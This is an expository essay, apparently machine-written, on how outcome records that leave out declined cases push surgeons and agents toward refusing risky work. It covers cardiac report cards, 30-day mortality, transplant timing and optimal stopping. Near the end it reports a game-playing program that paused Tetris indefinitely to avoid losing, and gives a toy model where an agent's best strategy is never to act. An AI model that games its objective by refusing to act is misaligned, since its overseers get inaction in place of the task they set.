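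Refused bypasses alone do not explain this harm. In the main estimates, sicker patients' chance of a bypass hardly changed. They became less likely to get angioplasty, in which a doctor opens the artery with a balloon, even though these report cards covered only bypass surgery. Dranove and colleagues suggest that hospitals became more cautious about all invasive treatment for sick patients, but they have no direct evidence of it. When they used only Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey for comparison, sicker patients' chance of a bypass did fall, by 0.96 points.

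Other researchers object that past hospital spending is an odd measure of illness. The dates are also open to question, because Kolstad writes that Pennsylvania's reports were not widely available until 1998. However, every surgeon in Schneider and Epstein's survey already knew of the report, and surgeons decide whether to refuse.

### Better surgery, or easier patients?

Report cards can also lead surgeons to operate better. Kolstad studied 89,406 bypass operations in Pennsylvania from before and after the 1998 report. Before the report, surgeons knew how many of their patients had died but not how many deaths to expect from their mix of cases. The risk-adjusted figure therefore gave new information to surgeons whose patients had been sicker or healthier than they seemed.

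The surgeons who learned the most about their own performance tended to improve the most, including many who found that they were better than they had thought. This information did not change how many patients they attracted, so money is an unlikely explanation. Kolstad attributes the improvement to a wish to perform well relative to colleagues, and estimates that this motive had about four times the effect of profit.

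Kolstad's measure of improvement is the adjusted death rate, which a surgeon can also lower by refusing patients who are sicker than their records suggest. To check for this, he looked at signs of illness that the state collected but did not use in its adjustment. He found some evidence that surgeons were selecting patients based on these signs, but the signs had a much weaker effect on deaths than the ones the state used. The check can't detect selection based on what a surgeon notices at the bedside but nobody records.

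The published rates contain information about skill. According to *The predictive accuracy of the New York State coronary artery bypass surgery* (2006), patients who chose a top-performing hospital or surgeon from the latest report were about half as likely to die as those who chose one from the bottom quarter. Good results did not bring in more patients, but the surgeons with the highest death rates were much more likely than others to retire or leave practice. Average results could therefore improve even if no individual surgeon improved.

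Some refusals may help the patient, if a better surgeon than the one who refused then accepts the case. Dranove and colleagues found that teaching hospitals in the two states took on sicker heart attack patients after the reports. In California, hospitals with high death rates began operating on healthier patients after the state published their results. The California data do not show whether the sicker patients went to better hospitals or went without surgery.

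Some studies found no general retreat from risk. In north-west England, the share of bypass patients at high risk rose from 15.4% to 18.2% after hospitals and surgeons began to publish results, while the death rate fell. But a steady average can hide refusals that fall on particular groups. Werner and colleagues found that the gap in bypass use between white and black patients in New York widened by 2 percentage points relative to other states after the report cards, and the gap between white and Hispanic patients widened by 3.4 points. Surgeons who treat race as a sign of unrecorded risk could produce this pattern without refusing many patients overall.

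There is good evidence that some bypass surgeons refused patients to protect their records, but much less evidence that these refusals raised deaths overall. The main study to find net harm covers the first few years of reporting in two states, and the studies that found benefits mostly leave out patients who did not have surgery. In their narrative review, *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues (2026) still credit public reporting with modest improvements in some outcomes and list the avoidance of high-risk cases among its possible harms. They did not formally assess the quality of each study, so their review does not settle the dispute.

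### Stents and cardiogenic shock

The evidence that doctors refuse patients is stronger for stenting, a form of angioplasty that leaves a small mesh tube in the artery to hold it open. Doctors often must decide whether to do it within minutes of a heart attack, when they may not know whether the patient can survive. Only some American states publish death rates for the procedure, so researchers can compare them with the states that don't.

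Waldo and colleagues used data from 2005 to 2011 to compare heart attack patients in New York and Massachusetts, which publish results, with patients in six north-eastern states that did not. Shahian and colleagues summarise the findings. After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of receiving the procedure were 19% lower in the reporting states. The odds of dying in hospital there were 29% lower among patients who had the procedure, 30% higher among those who did not, and 21% higher among all heart attack patients.

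A record that covers only the procedures performed would make reporting states look better. Cavender and colleagues used a registry of this kind, with 1.34 million procedures, and found 20% lower odds of death in reporting states. They acknowledged that it left out the patients whom doctors had turned away.

Waldo's comparison has its own weakness, since the states may differ in ways unrelated to reporting. Joynt and colleagues studied Medicare patients in a different set of states and also found fewer procedures in states that published results. But unlike Waldo, they found similar death rates among all heart attack patients.

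In cardiogenic shock, the heart is too damaged to pump enough blood, and many patients die even with treatment. In 2006, New York began leaving the most severe shock cases out of its stenting reports, so these patients' outcomes no longer affected a doctor's published rate. In 2005, 83 of these patients had stenting, compared with 133 in 2006, 146 in 2007 and 138 in 2008.

McCabe and colleagues looked at all New York heart attack patients in shock, whether or not they had the procedure. The share who had it rose from 30.5% in 2002–05 to 39.7% in 2006–12, and the share who died in hospital fell from 47.1% to 35.5%. Deaths also fell in the comparison states, but by less. Among the excluded patients who had the procedure, the death rate rose from 33.7% to between 45% and 50%, probably because doctors were accepting sicker patients. If the record had counted only patients who had the procedure,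 care would have appeared to get worse.

Some of the change had causes other than the new rule. Bangalore and colleagues found that the odds of the procedure for shock patients rose by 50% in New York but by 93% in Michigan, which had no public reporting. But McCabe's comparison group, which included Michigan, had a much smaller increase than New York. The estimated effect of the exclusion therefore depends on which states and patients New York is compared with.

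Massachusetts tried to improve the prediction instead. The share of its stenting procedures performed on patients in shock fell from 2.28% to 1.29% between 2003 and 2005. The state then added a "compassionate use" category to its risk model for patients such as those who arrived in a coma or needed resuscitation as the procedure began. Of the 96 heart attack or shock patients who qualified over the next two years, 69.8% died. The share of procedures performed on patients in shock rose to 1.7% by 2007.

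Both remedies give hospitals a new reason to record patients as sicker than they are. Massachusetts also let hospitals leave out patients at exceptional risk, but in 2009 its expert reviewers accepted only 7 of the 26 cases submitted. Leaving out many more patients would also make the reports less useful. In 2011, New York patients without shock, unstable circulation or a very recent heart attack had a death rate of 0.65%, too low to reliably distinguish good hospitals from bad ones.

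### Basketball's missed long shots

A basketball player's shooting percentage, shots made divided by shots taken, is another attempt-only rate. In the last seconds of a quarter, a player far from the basket can try a "heave", a throw the length of the court. Players in the NBA, the main North American league, made 25 of 640 heaves (3.9%) in the 2024–25 season, according to CBS Sports. A heave will almost certainly lower the percentage of a player who makes 45% of his shots, and some players have bonuses that depend on that percentage. Many players waited until just after the buzzer to throw so that the attempt would not count.

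Starting with the 2025–26 season, the NBA counts a missed end-of-quarter heave as an attempt by the team and not by the player, but a successful one still goes on the player's record. The Associated Press' *NBA revises 'heave rule' stats for deep end-of-quarter shots* defines these heaves as shots from at least 36 feet in the final three seconds of the first three quarters, on plays that start in the team's own half.

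A miss therefore leaves the player's percentage unchanged, just as not shooting does, and the threshold drops from the player's own percentage to zero. Counting a refusal as a failure also gives a threshold of zero, but by lowering the score for declining, whereas the NBA raised the score for failing. The change is safe in basketball because a team gains nothing by holding the ball as the quarter runs out, so almost any chance of scoring is better than none and there is no equivalent of patient F. If a hospital stopped counting deaths among patients with a low chance of survival but kept counting the survivors, surgeons would have a reason to operate on F.

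Under the new rule, players took 294 heaves through November 2025, compared with 151 by the same point a year earlier, according to league figures given to CHGO, a sports news site. They made seven, up from three the year before.

The rule is probably the main cause, because attempts also rose by 44% when the NBA's development league tried it a season earlier. But other things changed at the same time. Toronto's coach, Darko Rajaković, showed his players the trial data in training camp, and Oklahoma City's coach, Mark Daigneault, complained that referees were letting players take extra steps before these shots. Long shots at the end of the fourth quarter would be a useful comparison because a miss there still counts against the player.

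## Judging every case by survival to a fixed date

A hospital can also keep every patient on the record, whether or not the surgeon operates, and check who is alive on a fixed date, such as 30 days after the decision. A patient who is alive then adds 1 to the score, and a patient who has died takes off L. The expected score for operating is still p(1 + L) − L, but the expected score for declining is now q(1 + L) − L. Operating has the higher expected score when

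**p > q.**

Each patient's threshold is now that patient's chance of survival without surgery. L no longer affects the choice, because a death loses the same number of points with or without surgery. In the basic model's terms, a credit that varies by patient replaces the flat credit s. Nobody has to estimate q to award it, because the hospital records who survived, and the credit is correct on average over many patients.

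Among the six patients, p is higher than q for everyone except F, so the surgeon operates on A to E.

| How the record treats a refusal | Threshold for operating | Patients operated on | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a failure | 0 | all six | 2.70 |
| Leaves it out | the surgeon's current success rate | A only | 1.92 |
| By survival to the date | the patient's own q | A to E | 2.80 |

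The middle row assumes a surgeon who wants the highest possible rate and cares about nothing else.

If operating also carries a private burden worth k points, the condition becomes p − q > k/(1 + L), and the surgeon first turns away the patients who gain least from surgery. A very reluctant surgeon will still refuse too many. With L = 1 and k = 0.55, the gain has to exceed 0.275, so the surgeon operates only on B and C, for 2.27 expected survivors. Counting refusals as failures would lead this surgeon to operate on A to D, raising expected survivors to 2.72. The hospital can instead raise L to 10, which lowers the required gain to 0.05, and the surgeon then operates on A to E. No increase in L would give the surgeon a reason to operate on F.

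An operation with a low chance of success passes this test when the alternative is worse. Ernest Codman, an early campaigner for tracking surgical results, asked who with stomach cancer would refuse a 50% chance with a skilled surgeon. He also thought that only the most skilled and experienced surgeons should attempt such operations, as Shahian and colleagues note. The fixed-date score encourages this, because q includes whatever another surgeon would do. If one surgeon could give E a 10% chance and a colleague could give 20%, the first surgeon's expected score is higher when the colleague operates.

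### Following up the patients who had no operation

The threshold is q only if the hospital finds out what happened to the patients the surgeon declined. A 30-day survival rate after surgery has a fixed date, but it still counts only the patients who had the operation, so surgeons have the same incentive to refuse patients.

The American government publishes both kinds of record. Becker's Hospital Review lists the 30-day death rates that come from the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare. Five of them cover patients admitted with a condition: heart attack, heart failure, pneumonia, stroke or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A heart attack patient whom the surgeons turn down still counts. The sixth covers bypass surgery and, under the definition in the National Quality Forum's *Measure Worksheet 2558*, counts only patients who had the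 operation. (The forum is an American organisation that endorses measures of health care quality.)

Counting deaths in hospital is a poor substitute for counting deaths by a fixed date, because the hospital decides when patients leave. *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes*, a systematic review, describes a study by Baker and colleagues of what happened after hospitals' results became public. For most conditions, deaths in hospital fell while deaths soon after discharge rose. Deaths within 30 days fell for heart failure and obstructive lung disease but rose for stroke. Hospitals may have been sending patients home earlier for reasons other than public reporting, but counting only deaths in hospital would still have missed the rise in deaths after discharge.

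Surgeons still have a reason to avoid hard cases even when every patient is followed up. If 60% of a surgeon's patients survive, adding E to the list lowers that rate, because even the right decision gives E only a 10% chance. The surgeon can no longer protect the record by refusing to operate, but can still do so by discouraging the referral, much as a fertility clinic can turn a patient away before a cycle begins. Someone other than the surgeon, such as the emergency department, therefore has to decide who goes on the list. Risk adjustment also helps, if the model predicts survival from the patient's condition on arrival and not from the treatment that followed.

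### How the date changes the decision

Suppose an operation kills 12% of patients within 30 days, and 5% of the survivors die each year after that. With medical care instead, 2% die within 30 days, and 20% of the survivors die each year after that.

| Date | Alive after surgery | Alive with medical care |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 88% | 98% |
| One year after that | 84% | 78% |
| Five years after that | 68% | 32% |

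A surgeon scored at 30 days should decline all these patients, although surgery more than doubles their chance of being alive five years later. Let t be the number of years after day 30. The shares still alive are 0.88 × 0.95^t with surgery and 0.98 × 0.80^t with medical care, and they are equal when

t = ln(0.98/0.88) / ln(0.95/0.80) ≈ 0.63,

or about seven and a half months after day 30. At any earlier date p is below q, and at any later date it is above.

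An early date favours declining when surgery causes harm immediately but its benefits come later, though it can also miss harm that takes longer to appear. *Validity and significance of 30‐day mortality rate as a quality indicator* covers seven kinds of cancer surgery in a Japanese national database. Depending on the operation, only 38.7% to 53.3% of surgery-related deaths happened within 30 days. Cutoffs between 120 and 150 days captured at least 90% of them.

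The date may matter less for comparing hospitals with one another. For bypass surgery in New York, Mittel, Kim and colleagues (2022) reached the conclusion stated in their title, *Use of 90-day mortality does not change assessment of hospital quality*. But even if two hospitals kept the same ranking at every date, the better choice for their patients could switch from medical care to surgery as the date moved later.

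A later date also has drawbacks. By the time the results arrive, the surgeon may have changed methods or left, and the results include more deaths that have nothing to do with the decision.

### The dispute over day 30

Scoring survival at 30 days treats a death on day 2 the same as a death on day 29, and a patient who dies on day 31 the same as one who lives for another twenty years. It also ignores survivors' condition. Doctors raised these objections in 2014, after the National Quality Forum endorsed two measures of the death rate for bypass surgery, one from CMS and one from the Society of Thoracic Surgeons. *Appeals on CABG Surgery Measures* (Winkler, Lyzenga and colleagues, 2015) summarised the eight letters of appeal the forum received for the committee that had to rule on them.

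Toby Campbell, a palliative care doctor at the University of Wisconsin, described a patient who has no prospect of a good recovery. The surgical team switches to comfort care on day 10, and the patient dies peacefully the next day with the family present. Campbell considered this good care, but it counts as a failure in a record of 30-day survival.

An article by the surgeons Schwarze, Brasel and Mosenthal, submitted with the appeals, compares two patients after the same liver operation. One spends a day in intensive care and goes home after five days in hospital. The other spends 14 days on a ventilator and 33 days in hospital, then moves to a long-term hospital with a breathing tube in the neck. Both count as survivors at 30 days. The article recommends also reporting survival at 60 days and six months, time in intensive care, and where patients go when they leave hospital.

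Some operations are meant to relieve symptoms rather than prolong life. A surgeon may route the bowel around an incurable tumour to stop a patient's vomiting, and Schwarze and her co-authors would judge that operation by whether the vomiting stops. Comparing p with q is the wrong test for such a patient, because the relief may be worth a slightly shorter life.

The Society of Thoracic Surgeons' measure partly addresses the worry about delayed deaths. It counts every death before the patient leaves hospital, however late, and any death elsewhere within 30 days of the operation (*Response to Appeals Letters regarding 0119 Risk-Adjusted Operative Mortality for CABG*, 2014). A hospital therefore gains nothing by keeping a patient on life support until day 31 and then withdrawing it. But it could still improve its rate by moving the patient to a nursing home, because a death there on day 31 does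 not count.

The Yale group that developed the CMS measure defended it in *Response to Surgery Standing Committee Phase 1 Project Appeals letters* (YNHHSC Center for Outcome Research and Evaluation, 2014). The group noted that hospitals' adjusted death rates ranged from 1.5% to 9.3%, which suggested that many could improve. It also pointed to California, where the death rate after bypass surgery fell from 2.9% in 2003, the first year of mandatory reporting, to 2.2% in 2008. That rate covers only patients who had surgery, so it would also have fallen if surgeons had turned away sicker patients. The group's better argument was that more than 95% of bypass patients are alive after a year, so the conflict over comfort care should affect few of them.

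Both measures were kept. National Quality Forum (2018) documents show that its committee recommended the CMS measure again, and MDinteractive's *2026 MIPS Measure #445* lists the society's measure among those doctors can report under a Medicare payment programme.

### Evidence of waiting for day 30

Aslakson and Schwarze make the most direct claims, in their letters, that surgeons delay deaths. Aslakson, of Johns Hopkins Hospital, wrote that surgeons had told palliative care colleagues to "not come until 30 days after surgery". Schwarze wrote that surgeons who worry about their published results are more likely to refuse to withdraw life support before day 30.

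However, a survey by Schwarze and others, which the Yale group cited in reply to her, found no such link. It asked 912 surgeons to imagine a patient who has a stroke during a high-risk operation and asks, seven days later, to come off life support. Sixty-three percent said they were unlikely to agree. Concern about performance measures was about equally common among those who would agree (25%) and those who would not (27%). Surgeons were less willing to agree if their own error had caused the stroke (33%, against 41% otherwise), so guilt or a sense of responsibility may explain some of the refusals that critics blame on the 30-day rate. But surgeons may be unwilling to tell a researcher that they put their results before a patient's wishes.

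A news story in Deccan Herald shows how hard it is to tell these motives apart. A 94-year-old woman in Boston had a heart valve replaced and suffered one complication after another. Two weeks later her geriatricians wanted to ask her whether she wished to continue aggressive treatment, but her surgeons were optimistic and declined. The discussion did not take place until day 30, and she died on day 31, after doctors withdrew life support. The surgeons may have been protecting their record or may have believed she would recover.

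If many surgeons waited until day 30 to withdraw treatment, deaths should rise just afterwards. Bryan Maxwell, an anaesthetist, and his colleagues looked for this in 595,089 American hospital stays for major heart surgery. They found that the daily risk of death changed abruptly twice, at about day 6 and day 30. Maxwell suggested that the 30-day measure may influence when doctors withdraw treatment, though his team accepted that there could be a medical cause (Medical Xpress, 2014). The 95% confidence interval for the second change ran from day 20 to day 35, so it may have come well before day 30.

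Two later studies found no increase in deaths immediately after day 30. Hua and colleagues studied bypass patients in New York and Massachusetts, two states that publish results. Qiu, Freundlich and colleagues (2019), in *Using a National Representative Sample to Evaluate the Integrity*, examined 1,725,291 surgical cases at 158 American hospitals. They compared deaths on days 26 to 30 with deaths on days 31 to 35 at each hospital, and no hospital had a statistically significant increase.

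The second study's hospital-by-hospital test is weaker than its size suggests. The paper appears to describe a rank test comparing five earlier daily death rates with five later ones. Even if all five later rates were higher than all five earlier ones, the strongest possible result, the two-sided p-value would be 2/252, or about 0.008. Qiu and colleagues required a p-value of 0.00029 or less because they were testing 158 hospitals. On this reading, no hospital could have failed the test, however many deaths it delayed.

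Their survival curve for all the hospitals combined is better evidence. It has no sharp drop around day 30, although they judged this by eye and could count only deaths in hospital. A large national effect therefore seems unlikely, but a few surgeons could be delaying deaths without visibly changing the curve.

### A heart transplant programme and the one-year mark

ProPublica (2019) obtained recordings of staff meetings at Newark Beth Israel Medical Center in New Jersey in which doctors openly discussed such a motive. The date was one year after a transplant, and regulators considered survival to that date when deciding whether a programme could keep its Medicare funding.

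Darryl Young received a new heart there in September 2018, suffered brain damage and never woke up. Six of the hospital's 38 heart transplant patients from that year died within a year of surgery, a survival rate of 84.2%, compared with about 91.5% nationally. Young's death would have lowered the hospital's rate to 81.6%. In April 2019 the programme's director, Mark Zucker, told colleagues to keep Young alive until at least June 30, when the next national report was due. He also advised them not to offer the family the option of comfort care for Young until September, a year after the transplant.

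Zucker called this unethical but practical, telling staff that "you haven't saved anybody if your program gets shut down". His argument depended on the regulator's power to investigate a programme, and eventually withdraw its funding, if survival fell too far below the expected rate. One more death could therefore matter far more to a struggling programme than to one with good results.

The date also affected patients who were less ill. Three people familiar with Yosry Awad's case said he was well enough to go home in May 2019, but according to his medical record, he would stay in hospital "to hit his one year anniversary". Staff recalled a lung transplant patient who stayed until day 366, left for a rehabilitation centre and died the same day. The hospital said selected excerpts from complex medical discussions could be misleading.

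CMS sent inspectors after the story appeared. In December 2019 they found that the programme had put patients in "immediate jeopardy", the most serious level of violation, as ProPublica later reported. This was mainly because the hospital had repeatedly failed to carry out its own recommendations after operations went wrong. Doctors had written that the prognosis was poor for a patient whose details matched Young's, but the inspectors found no evidence that anyone had told the next of kin. The hospital disputed some of the findings and said it had kept the family informed.

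These findings support the family's complaint about secrecy, but the evidence that the survival rate influenced Young's care comes from the recordings. The hospital reorganised its oversight of the programme, and Zucker is no longer on its staff. Young died in September 2022, according to ProPublica, almost three years after his transplant began to count as a success.

The one-year transplant survival rate leaves out patients who never receive an organ. Including them would give programmes less reason to refuse patients, but it would not have changed the incentive to keep Young alive until the first anniversary of his transplant.

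### Counting everyone with a disease

A registry can include declined patients by enrolling everyone who has the disease instead of everyone who has the procedure. A bypass registry, for example, would become a registry of severe coronary disease, and patients would stay in it even if a surgeon declined to operate.

The death rate in a registry can depend heavily on which patients it includes. *Mechanical Complications After Acute Myocardial Infarction*, a small study, followed 59 patients in a regional referral network who had structural heart damage, such as a tear, after a heart attack. Within 30 days, 35 of them (59.3%) died. The death rate was 45.7% among those who had surgery or another definitive invasive treatment and 79.2% among those who did not. A registry of procedures would have shown only the 45.7% rate and missed 19 of the 35 deaths.

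As with the NELA and NoLap figures, the gap does not measure the benefit of treatment, because doctors chose whom to treat. Patients also had to live long enough to reach the operating theatre, so some of the earliest deaths would have been counted as untreated whatever the doctors had planned. A larger registry would have the same problem. It could show how a hospital's patients fare overall, but finding out whether the hospital refuses too many patients would require comparing it with hospitals that treat similar patients differently.

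Dranove and colleagues' study of report cards gives the clearest comparison of the two ways of counting, because the two death rates moved in opposite directions. But the researchers made the count of all heart attack patients themselves, afterwards, and the surgeons' published results still covered only operations.

South Korea has published hospitals' results for heart attack patients. *Public Reporting on the Quality of Care* covers 67,191 of these patients from 2009 to 2012. Death rates at 30 days and one year fell overall, but neither changed for STEMI, the type of heart attack that usually involves a complete blockage of an artery. According to the paper, reporting made only a marginal difference to care.

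Britain's NELA and NoLap audits already provide parts of a disease registry for emergency bowel surgery. Combining them would require the same entry rules for patients who have an operation and those who don't, but NELA currently covers a wider range of emergencies than NoLap.

None of these studies compares how often surgeons refuse patients under the two kinds of registry. A disease registry would also give doctors a reason to manipulate the diagnosis. If a hospital's published rate covers everyone with a perforated bowel, a doctor could protect it by recording a dying patient under another condition, such as sepsis.

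### Shared patients and small numbers

In a procedure registry, the surgeon who operated is the obvious person to hold responsible. Responsibility is less obvious in a disease registry, where a patient may have seen an emergency doctor, a cardiologist and two surgeons at different hospitals.

Scoring every surgeon who saw the patient on the result can make surgeons too willing to refuse. Suppose two equally good surgeons could each give patient C a 0.50 chance of survival. If the first expects the second to operate, then q is also 0.50 for the first, and operating doesn't raise the first surgeon's expected score. Even a small personal burden from operating then makes refusing the better choice for that surgeon. If both surgeons reason this way, nobody operates and C's chance is 0.20.

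Counting the result for the hospital solves this, because the hospital's choice is between 0.50 and 0.20. But each surgeon then has only a small share in the score. The hospital could also avoid the result by sending C to another hospital, unless results are counted for a whole region.

The other difficulty is that chance can hide the effect of wrong decisions. Suppose a surgeon sees 200 patients a year, of whom 20 are like E and the other 180 have an even chance of survival. Refusing all 20 reduces the expected number of survivors by 20 × 0.08 = 1.6 a year, but the annual number varies with a standard deviation of about 6.7. The cumulative loss would take about 70 years to reach two standard deviations of the total number of survivors over that period. The right decision still gives the surgeon a higher expected score, but nobody could use the record to show that the surgeon had been making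 the wrong one.

Even simple rates for a procedure can be based on too few cases to be useful. In March 2015, a National Quality Forum committee reviewed a death rate for removal of the oesophagus. Of the 23 members who voted, 16 rated its reliability low and three found the evidence insufficient, and the committee did not recommend renewing the measure's endorsement (*Surgery Phase 2, 2014 Standing Committee*, 2015). Pooling several years or several surgeons gives steadier figures but makes it harder to see who is responsible for them.

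### Counting time alive

A hospital could measure how long each patient lives, up to a limit, instead of checking who is alive on one date. The average of these times is called the restricted mean survival time. With a one-year limit, a patient who dies after three months contributes three months to the average, and anyone who lives for a year or more contributes twelve. On a graph of the share of patients still alive over time, this average is the area under the curve up to the limit.

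The table applies this to the earlier example, assuming that deaths in the first 30 days are evenly spread.

| Limit | Average time alive with surgery | Average time alive with medical care |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 28.2 days | 29.7 days |
| One year after that | 11.2 months | 11.5 months |
| Five years after that | 47.5 months | 36.4 months |

With the middle limit, the two methods favor different treatments. On that date, 84% of surgical patients are alive, compared with 78% of those who had medical care, but the medical patients have lived nine days longer on average because fewer of them died at the start. Surgical patients' average time alive becomes the higher of the two only about 16 months after day 30, more than eight months after their survival rate does. A patient has reason to prefer medical care if they hope to attend a wedding in six months, but surgery if they hope to see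 a young child grow up.

Counting time alive also removes the sudden reward for reaching a date. Under a one-year survival rate, Young's death would have counted as a failure on day 364 but a success on day 366. If the programme had been scored on days alive, up to a limit of one year, the two outcomes would have differed by one day in 365. It would have had far less reason to keep him alive until the anniversary, although each extra day before then would still have earned a little credit, whether or not he was conscious. A hospital could give less credit for days in poor health, but it would have to decide how much a day in Young's condition was worth.

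The method still needs a time limit, and the table shows that the choice of limit can change which treatment looks better. It also needs the date of each death, both for declined patients and for those who had surgery.

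## Declining one case and waiting for the next

A surgeon may turn down a donor liver to wait for a better one. The next liver may offer a higher chance of success, but the patient may die before it arrives. Optimal stopping theory covers such choices, in which offers come one at a time and the agent must accept each one or lose it. The theory includes methods for calculating the continuation value, which is the expected value of declining the current offer and waiting.

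### When to stop waiting

Suppose each organ gives the patient a chance of long-term survival between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Each time the surgeon declines an organ, the patient has a 0.9 chance of living until the next offer. Without a transplant, the patient will eventually die of the disease.

Let R be the continuation value, here the patient's chance of long-term survival if the surgeon declines the current organ and chooses well afterwards. The surgeon should accept any organ worth more than R. The next organ has a chance R of being worth less than that, in which case the surgeon declines again and the patient's prospects are still R. Otherwise the surgeon accepts, and the organ is worth (1 + R)/2 on average. The average of the two results, weighted by their chances, is R² + (1 − R)(1 + R)/2, or (1 + R²)/2. The patient lives to receive the next offer with a chance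 of 0.9, so

**R = 0.9(1 + R²)/2.**

The solution is R = (1 − √0.19)/0.9, or about 0.63, so the surgeon should decline an organ with a 60% chance of success, even though that organ is better than most.

The cut-off depends on how long the patient can wait. If the chance of living until the next offer is 0.99, the cut-off rises to 0.87, and if it is 0.5, the cut-off falls to 0.27. So the surgeon should accept an organ with a 50% chance of success for the sickest patient but refuse it for the other two. If a record shows only that the surgeon refused such an organ, we can't tell whether the refusal was a mistake.

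The cut-off also depends on how many offers are still to come. With the original 0.9 chance, the surgeon should accept any organ if no more will come. The cut-off is 0.45 if one more may come, 0.54 if two may, and 0.61 if five may.

### Adding a penalty for each refusal

Now suppose the surgeon loses f points for every refusal, where one point is the value of a patient's long-term survival. The cut-off c then satisfies c = 0.9(1 + c²)/2 − f. The table shows how the penalty affects the surgeon's choices and the patient.

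| Penalty per refusal (f) | Cut-off | Chance the patient dies waiting | Chance of long-term survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 14% | 70% |
| 0.1 | 0.44 | 7% | 67% |
| 0.2 | 0.29 | 4% | 62% |
| 0.45 | 0 | 0% | 50% |

When the penalty f is 0.45, the surgeon accepts every organ. Waiting and then taking the next organ, whatever its quality, is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 on average, and the penalty cancels this exactly.

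As the penalty rises, fewer patients die on the waiting list but more die overall, because patients receive worse organs. A regulator who counted only deaths on the waiting list would conclude that the penalty was working.

The cut-off also falls to zero if the hospital marks the patient as a failure at the first refusal and closes the record there. Declining then scores the same whether the patient dies the next day or receives an excellent organ a week later. Scoring survival to a fixed date gives credit for the later organ, as long as the date leaves enough time for one to arrive.

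Some penalty may be right if a refusal harms somebody else, since an organ can deteriorate while the transplant service looks for another taker. If each refusal leads to an average of 0.1 fewer survivals among other patients, the surgeon should count that loss and use a cut-off of 0.44. Surgeons may also overestimate the organs still to come and wait too long, but only records of real offers could show whether they do.

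### Keeping a place free

The same problem arises when patients compete for an operating theatre or an intensive care bed. Suppose a hospital can do only one more operation tonight. Patient E is on the ward and cannot wait, and patient B may arrive within the hour. Surgery raises E's chance of survival by 0.08 and B's by 0.30. If r is the chance that B arrives, keeping the theatre free has an expected gain of 0.30r. The surgeon should operate on E when 0.08 is greater than 0.30r, or when r is below about 27%.

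When a hospital has several places, the cut-off for treating the current patient is the expected gain that one more place would add for later patients. Suppose three patients will arrive in turn, and each patient's gain from treatment is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the hospital has only one place and saves it, it can treat the second patient if that patient's gain is above 0.5 and otherwise treat the third. This gives an expected gain of 0.625, which is the cut-off for the first patient. If the hospital has two places and saves both, it can treat both later patients, for an expected gain of 1. Using one place now leaves one for the later patients, with an expected gain of 0.625, so the cut-off for the first patient is the difference, 0.375.

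Waiting for a better organ may benefit the same patient, but when a surgeon keeps a theatre free, patient E loses a chance of survival for patient B's sake. E's record will probably show a refusal followed by a death. Judged on its own, that refusal looks like a mistake, because the reason for it is visible only in the whole caseload. A refusal penalty would push the surgeon towards treating patients in order of arrival until the places ran out.

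A surgeon who wants to avoid work could also claim to be saving the theatre for someone who needs it more. The hospital can check this claim only if it knows how often such patients arrive.

### Agents that never act

A scoring rule can also reward waiting too heavily. Suppose an agent earns one point for every round it stays in a game, earns nothing for a success, and has a 5% chance of elimination each time it acts. The best strategy is never to act, which earns 100 points over 100 rounds, while acting every round earns about 19 on average.

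Paying one extra point for each success helps less than one might expect. Let W be the points the agent can expect from later rounds. Declining earns 1 + W, and acting earns 0.95(2 + W) on average, because an agent that fails gets nothing for the round and is out of the game. Acting is better only when W is below 18. In a game of 100 rounds, that is true only in the last 13, so the agent declines in the first 87. An employee who would lose a job after one more bad result has a similar reason to do nothing.

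A computer program showed this kind of inaction in 2013. The programmer Tom Murphy had written it to play old Nintendo games without knowing their rules. The program first examined the console's memory while a person played, looking for values that tended to rise, such as the score. It then tested many sequences of button presses and chose those that raised these values the most.

The program was very bad at Tetris, in which the player fits falling blocks together to complete rows. It completed none, and the pile grew until the next block would have ended the game. The program then paused the game and left it paused. Murphy had not told it to avoid losing, but pausing was the only option that did not lead to a loss.

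The same program used the pause button more productively in the game Bubble Bobble. With one life left and monsters close by, it paused for about a thousand frames, or 17 seconds of play, and tested random sequences until it found a good one. It then resumed and killed three monsters. Murphy suspected that pausing also counted as slight progress, because a few values in memory, such as the position in the music, kept rising.

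In Bubble Bobble, the program waited until it found a better option, but in Tetris there was probably no good option left. A penalty for pausing would have made it lose at Tetris sooner without teaching it to stack blocks.

Murphy had a similar problem with an early version that played Super Mario Bros. It tried several random continuations of each move and used the worst result to judge how dangerous the move was. This helped Mario jump over enemies but made him hesitate at the edge of medium-sized pits, because some continuations ended in a fall. Murphy later stopped using the worst result, reasoning that nothing forces a player to follow a bad sequence after finding a better one.

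### Learning from cases that the agent declined

The surgeon in these examples knows the chances of success, but most agents have to learn them, and they often don't find out what would have happened in the cases they decline.

Suppose patients with an illness have a 55% chance of survival without surgery. A new operation has a survival rate of either 80% or 20%, and the surgeon considers the two equally likely. The average is 50%, so a surgeon who will see only one such patient should decline to operate.

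With two patients, the surgeon should try the operation on the first. If that patient lives, the chance that the operation is the good version rises to 80%, and the second patient's chance of surviving surgery becomes 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If the first patient dies, the surgeon declines to operate on the second. The expected number of survivors is 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.68 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 1.115, compared with 1.10 if the surgeon never operates.

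The first patient's chance of survival falls by 5 percentage points so that the second's can rise by 6.5 on average. A surgeon would need the first patient's informed consent to do this, whatever the net effect on survival. A surgeon who can read another hospital's results may not need to try the operation. How much an agent should attempt therefore depends on what it can learn without acting, and machine learning researchers have studied several versions of this problem.

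### Saying "I don't know" and seeing the answer

In the simplest version for a cautious learner, a learner that declines a question is then shown the answer. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines a learner that must either answer to within a set accuracy or say "I don't know". A single inaccurate answer fails the whole run, and the chance of a failed run must stay below a set limit. The learner must also keep its total number of "I don't know" answers below a fixed bound, even if an opponent chooses the questions.

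One of their examples is a bar with n regular customers. One customer starts a fight whenever he is there, unless a second customer is there to keep the peace. The learner has to predict from each night's crowd whether there will be a fight, and it begins with a list of all n(n − 1) pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker. If every pair still on the list gives the same prediction, the learner makes that prediction. Otherwise it answers "I don't know", is told the outcome, and crosses off at least one pair. With ten customers it answers "I don't know" at most 89 times, while a learner that memorised the result for each possible crowd might need to do so 1,024 times.

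The same method works for any finite list of rules. If the list has n rules, the learner says "I don't know" at most n − 1 times. The method assumes that the right rule is on the list and that the learner observes the answers without error.

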